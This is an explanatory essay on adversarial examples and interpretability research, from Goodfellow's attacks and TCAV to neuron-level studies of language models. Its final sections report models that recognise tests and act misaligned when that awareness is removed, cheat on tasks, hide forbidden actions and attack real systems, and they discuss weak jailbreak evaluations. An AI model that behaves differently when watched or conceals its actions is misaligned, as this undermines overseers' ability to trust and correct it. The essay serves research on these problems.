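$$\tilde J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\theta, x', y).$$

The program recalculates $x'$ as the weights change, so the network always trains on examples aimed at its current weaknesses. On the digits, this cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Adversarial training also reduced a large network's error on unaltered digits from 1.14% to 0.78%.

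Adversarial training was less of a solution than it first appeared. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the network was still 81.4% confident on average when an altered digit fooled it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio later tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photos. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they found that the fast method produced error rates of 63–69% there. Adversarial training protected well against one-step attacks but gave little protection against attacks that take many small steps.

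In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT therefore trained against a many-step attack, which comes closer to the real aim:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker looks for the worst change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε, and training adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible against it. This makes training much slower, because every step includes an attack, and it also reduces accuracy. In the *Ian Goodfellow* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded while he was still at Google Brain, Goodfellow said that the improvement on unaltered digits had not carried over to other datasets or to stronger attacks, and that against a really strong adversary "you tend to have to give something up".

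### Printed and photographed images

This earlier work assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the model. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether the changes would still fool a model that saw the image through a camera. Goodfellow was by then at OpenAI, and the other two were at Brain.

They altered ImageNet photos to fool Inception v3, a Google classifier, by at most 16 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They printed the originals and the altered versions on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and had software crop out each picture. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. Besides the fast method, they tried an attack that takes many small steps and another that takes small steps towards whichever label the network thinks least likely. These are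 the shares that the network got right:

| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The fast method, the crudest attack, held up best when the images were printed and photographed. The attack that worked almost perfectly on image files depended on fine adjustments that printing and photography mostly destroyed. When the attacker could choose images that the fast method had already caused the network to misclassify with high confidence, the network classified only 5.1% of the photographed versions correctly. Some of the prints also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

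Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their images to survive being photographed, so a determined attacker could presumably do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and found that ordinary attacks stopped working once printed, a less alarming result than in 2016. But when the researchers used the model's predictions on the photographed prints to calculate the changes, the model's accuracy often fell to zero.

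### Flawed models or fragile patterns?

Goodfellow attributed adversarial examples to flaws in the models, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that much of the problem lies in the data. They argued that images contain patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to discourage their use.

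To define this, take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $f$ be any function that gives a number for each image. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst permitted change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

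Suppose, with invented numbers, that furriness scores 0.8 on average and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. It still scores 0.7 after the attack, so it is robust. If a faint texture scores 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its score drops to −0.2. The texture is useful until an attack makes it point to the wrong class.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photo slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the photos looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on only these photos and tested it on unaltered photos with true labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had relabelled every photo of a given class as the same other class. Guessing would give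 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is more striking because everything a person could see in those training photos was matched with the wrong class. The new network could not have learned to recognise real cats from the alterations if they had been meaningless quirks of the original network.

The online journal *Distill* published several responses. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the version with fixed swaps to rule this out, since robust features there count against the right answer.

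In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019), who thanked Olah for helping to motivate the work, built adversarial examples to fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled that network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Examples made by a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples, with the swapped labels, classified only 2.5% of real photos correctly. So some adversarial examples come from quirks of one model rather than from useful features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples came from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough.

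Later work suggests that the fragile features are less useful than they seemed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined whether they help outside the usual training on labelled images. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarises the findings, saying that the features work poorly when a network learns without labels or must apply what it has learned to another task. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another possible cause, superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units.

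The two main explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. Linearity explains how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, and fragile patterns help explain why the same changes fool separately trained networks. If networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, that would also explain why making them robust reduces their accuracy.

### Would anyone attack this way?

By 2018 researchers had written dozens of papers on defending against tiny changes to a model's input, and many cited security as a motivation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most of these papers defended against an attacker who doesn't exist. Goodfellow was a co-author, and four of the five authors worked at Google Brain.

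Nearly all the papers assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. A popular justification was that somebody could subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that this person could knock the sign over instead, which always works and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Somebody illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match does need to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers won't mind if the picture is visibly cropped. The group looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change and could not find a compelling one.

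The standard rules are a poor measure of how visible a change is. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but changes many pixel values a lot. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest known defence for handwritten digits, the one from Madry's group. It held up well under the standard rules but failed every time they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the image produced an error after a median of six tries. An attacker could also submit unaltered images until the model got one wrong, which is easier when a defence has lowered ordinary accuracy.

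Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on two points, and the paper includes his objections. They thought a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He answered that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds errors reliably even though it produces only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. He wanted designers to estimate how often an attacker would be present. In one comparison from his own work, a defended model was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its use. He also defended research on tiny changes to inputs as basic science that might help security later.

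The criticism seems right about security, and Goodfellow's second point seems right about science. He and his 2014 co-authors had intended tiny changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and they hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but so far none had. Even scoring proved difficult. Later researchers showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported, often because the original tests used attacks that got stuck.

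*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to better testing that Goodfellow wrote with Nicholas Carlini and others, gives another reason to care about adversarial examples. An attacker can often reduce a classifier that outperforms people on ordinary images to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. Goodfellow had become less sure of this, and told Fridman that he now saw adversarial examples more as a "security liability" than as proof that something was uniquely wrong with machine learning.

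### Robustness in 2026

Even the toy problem of making image classifiers robust to small changes in images remains open. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. A typical benchmark allows the attacker to change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and classifiers that do very well on unaltered images still make many more mistakes on the altered ones.

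Much of the field now studies language models, where people try to write inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Rando and colleagues, at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue that this shift has made the problem harder to define and measure. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if, for example, a picture of a cat gets the label "dog", and anyone can count how often that happens. Harmful answers are harder to count because they have no formal definition. There is also no obvious equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, since a safeguard is supposed to hold whatever the user writes.

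Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges label any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Automatic searches for the worst input also work less well on text than on images, so a defence may pass only because the test was weak. Companies update their models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard for others to repeat.

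Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case, which is what matters against a determined attacker. They also consider the more hopeful view that the problem looks harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real threats, which is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. Rando and colleagues would keep both kinds of work but have each paper say which kind it is. Showing that a deployed system is vulnerable can be valuable even when nobody can define harm precisely. For scientific progress, they recommend returning to small, well-defined problems, much as Goodfellow had intended in 2014.

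## Interpretability: Olah's features and Kim's concepts

A classifier that relies on patterns people don't notice can do well on a test for reasons nobody knows. Interpretability researchers look for those reasons, and the ones at Google Brain asked three different questions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that scores photos for how likely they are to show a doctor. Some researchers asked which pixels mattered to the score, which is what a saliency map is meant to show. Olah asked what the units inside the network respond to. Kim asked whether a concept a person cares about, such as "woman", influenced the score.

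### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

The simplest saliency map is a picture of a gradient. If $h_k(x)$ is the network's score for label $k$, the brightness of pixel $i$ in the map is

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which is large when a small change to that pixel would move the score a lot. Goodfellow's fast attack starts from much the same calculation, but the attacker uses the gradient to alter the image, while the interpretability researcher displays it.

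In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow, Kim and colleagues asked whether saliency maps depend at all on what the network has learned. The maps often look convincing. If the map for a photo of a bird traces the bird, people naturally conclude that the network was looking at the bird.

In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the map. This removed what the network had learned about birds, so a map that reflects learning should change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network to more than 95% accuracy on them, which it could reach only by memorising the labels. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

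Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture without training. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its maps still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

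*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that other factors can confound the comparison between trained and random networks. On tasks designed to account for these factors, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but doesn't justify returning to judging maps by eye. Kim later co-wrote a proof that the importance popular methods assign to a feature is not enough to infer how a model behaves.

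### How TCAV works

Even a reliable saliency map covers only one picture. If the maps of two cat photos highlight the ears, we still can't tell how much ears matter when the network classifies cats in general. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure that kind of influence with a single number.

To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, the user collects photos of striped things and random photos. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in one case, and they don't have to come from the training data. The user then runs both sets through the network, which doesn't need retraining, and records the activations at one layer, $f(x)$.

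Next, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface through the space of activations. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to that surface, points towards the striped examples and has length 1.

The user then takes each zebra photo and calculates how the zebra score would respond to a small step in that direction:

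$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network from the chosen layer to the zebra score. In a layer with only two units, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Since this is positive, moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is above zero. If $S is above zero for 80 of 100 zebra photos, "striped" scores 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of $S$, not its size, so 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo would score 1.

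Any two sets of photos will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5 in a t-test. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the test eliminated "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

Many of the surviving results were unsurprising, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and of huskies to dogsleds. Others revealed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

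### Checking TCAV against known answers

Explanations of a network are hard to check, so Kim and colleagues built a case where they could check them. They wrote captions into photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Then they tested each network on photos without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been relying on the picture.

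The TCAV scores matched the results of this test. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every level of caption noise, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it.

The researchers also showed saliency maps for these networks to 50 people recruited online, who rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against the two kinds of map tested, but weaker evidence for TCAV, because the researchers didn't ask the same people to interpret TCAV scores.

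In the medical case, the model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high, which was consistent with the model's known tendency to grade many grade 1 cases as 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The team had used TCAV to find a plausible cause for the error, but did not correct the model to see whether the error went away.

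### Objections to TCAV

The result depends on the examples the user chooses. When Kim and colleagues defined "CEO" with a set of photos and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept, the top three were pinstripes. The direction had apparently represented the suits in the photos. The test against random photos wouldn't catch this, because a direction that consistently represents suits would pass it.

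Kim and colleagues suggested using this sorting to expose biases in the examples. They also proposed replacing the random photos with photos of related concepts, so that the direction separates stripes from dots and meshes instead of from everything else. Neither remedy is designed to stop deliberate tampering. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes adversarial attacks on TCAV and similar tools.

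A deeper objection is that the model's score for a class can be sensitive to a concept the model doesn't use. $S$ measures how the score would change if the activations moved along $v$. If most of the striped photos show animals on grassland, $v$ will partly represent grassland, and the zebra score may rise for that reason. A step along $v$ may also produce activations that no real photo would.

To address this, Kim co-wrote a follow-up whose purpose she sums up as "Make TCAV causal", and in 2020 she helped develop concept bottleneck models, which have built-in concepts whose influence people can control. These models lack one of TCAV's main attractions, which is that it works on networks that are already trained.

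TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone thinks to test. In 2022, Kim and three colleagues concluded that existing methods can check a model for a misleading association that people already suspect, but that many are little help in finding an unsuspected one. She had already worked on this problem, with a 2019 method for discovering concepts automatically.

### Learning concepts from a chess program

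A program that plays chess better than any person may have concepts that people lack. Kim first studied how AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts. She then worked with Lisa Schut and others to find strategies in AlphaZero that were new to people and to teach them to four grandmasters. Their study first appeared in 2023, and *PNAS* published it in 2025.

The researchers measured how well each grandmaster did on positions that required a particular concept, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on positions they hadn't seen. The grandmasters did better afterward. Kim calls this quantitative evidence that people can learn something only machines have learned. Four players is a very small sample, but the test is more demanding than most in interpretability, because a convincing but wrong explanation should not help anyone play better chess.

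Kim has also continued to criticize the field's tools. In 2024 she, Robert Geirhos and three others published *Don't trust your eyes*, a paper on the unreliability of feature visualizations. Olah had helped popularize that method at Brain.

### Olah's route: from features to circuits

Feature visualization starts with a random image and adjusts it until a chosen unit responds strongly. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, the program repeats the step

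$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay fixed, as in an adversarial attack, but the aim is to find out what the unit responds to. Olah published a detailed account with Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert in 2017. The two approaches to interpretability were complementary, and Olah and his co-authors lent Kim's team code to visualise its concept vectors. An earlier picture of what a network took to be a dumbbell had included an arm holding it. TCAV later found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell label than the other concepts tested.

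At OpenAI, Olah moved from studying single units to studying circuits, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (2020), which he wrote with Nick Cammarata and others, traced how a network builds a car detector from detectors for parts such as wheels and windows. The plan was to understand a whole network piece by piece.

Some units were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated things. The most famous of these polysemantic neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, which Olah and his colleagues developed at Anthropic, was superposition.

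A small example shows how a layer could store more features than it has units. Two units can hold three features if each feature is a direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so nothing is lost. If the first two are present together, their readings are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is zero. Packing features like this is therefore useful only if they rarely occur together. It also makes single units hard to interpret, because the first unit in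 the example helps represent all three features.

If networks work this way, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. Anthropic's main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### Are neural networks already clean?

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since concluded that he and Olah misread the evidence. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have a describable function and that researchers can study them directly.

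Part of the case concerns GoogLeNet, where *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind. The network's last layer had seemed especially tangled, but Cammarata found 99–100% of its neurons easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the network's size and training data unchanged. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

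In 2023 an Anthropic study of a small language model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's preliminary audit of a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, many neurons that look polysemantic have expanded from a single idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

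In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers, which use only some groups of neurons for each piece of text, raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The team, which includes Cammarata, concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

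Support came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower finding than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated jobs at different times.

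The most direct challenge is a pseudonymous post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. This matters for the hope of understanding whole networks, because a person can't follow 286,000 neurons per token, however clearly each one is labelled. It doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which the post leaves for a later study.

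Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A transformer's layers pass information along in a shared vector, the residual stream. Linsefors expects features to share space there but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons without superposition being wrong in general. The neurons look much easier to interpret than they did in 2023, though much of the evidence comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Cammarata's work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

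### The turn towards immediate safety uses

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand networks completely, and Google DeepMind's team did so months before Cammarata's essay appeared. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that their team would focus on problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer and measure progress on concrete tasks.

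One reason was disappointment with the field's progress. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, and then found it hard to say what the better scores were good for. It had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Nanda and colleagues also thought that newer models were better to study because they now cheat on tasks and detect when they are being tested. But they thought the strongest argument was that the new approach looked likely to make a difference.

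Their leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is much closer to Kim's method than to a full map of features, since a person picks a concept and defines it by contrasting examples. It also goes beyond TCAV because Lindsey's team changed the activations and observed the resulting behaviour, which partly answers the objection about sensitivity and use.

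In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. Nanda and colleagues regard the ambitious research as one bet among several and did not call for an end to it.

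Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, says the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than disappointment. Safety teams have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

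In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe how they used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Training rewards descriptions for accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that they are true, so the researchers checked these cases by other methods. In its June *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic still calls sparse autoencoders, an older tool, valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations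 to interpret.
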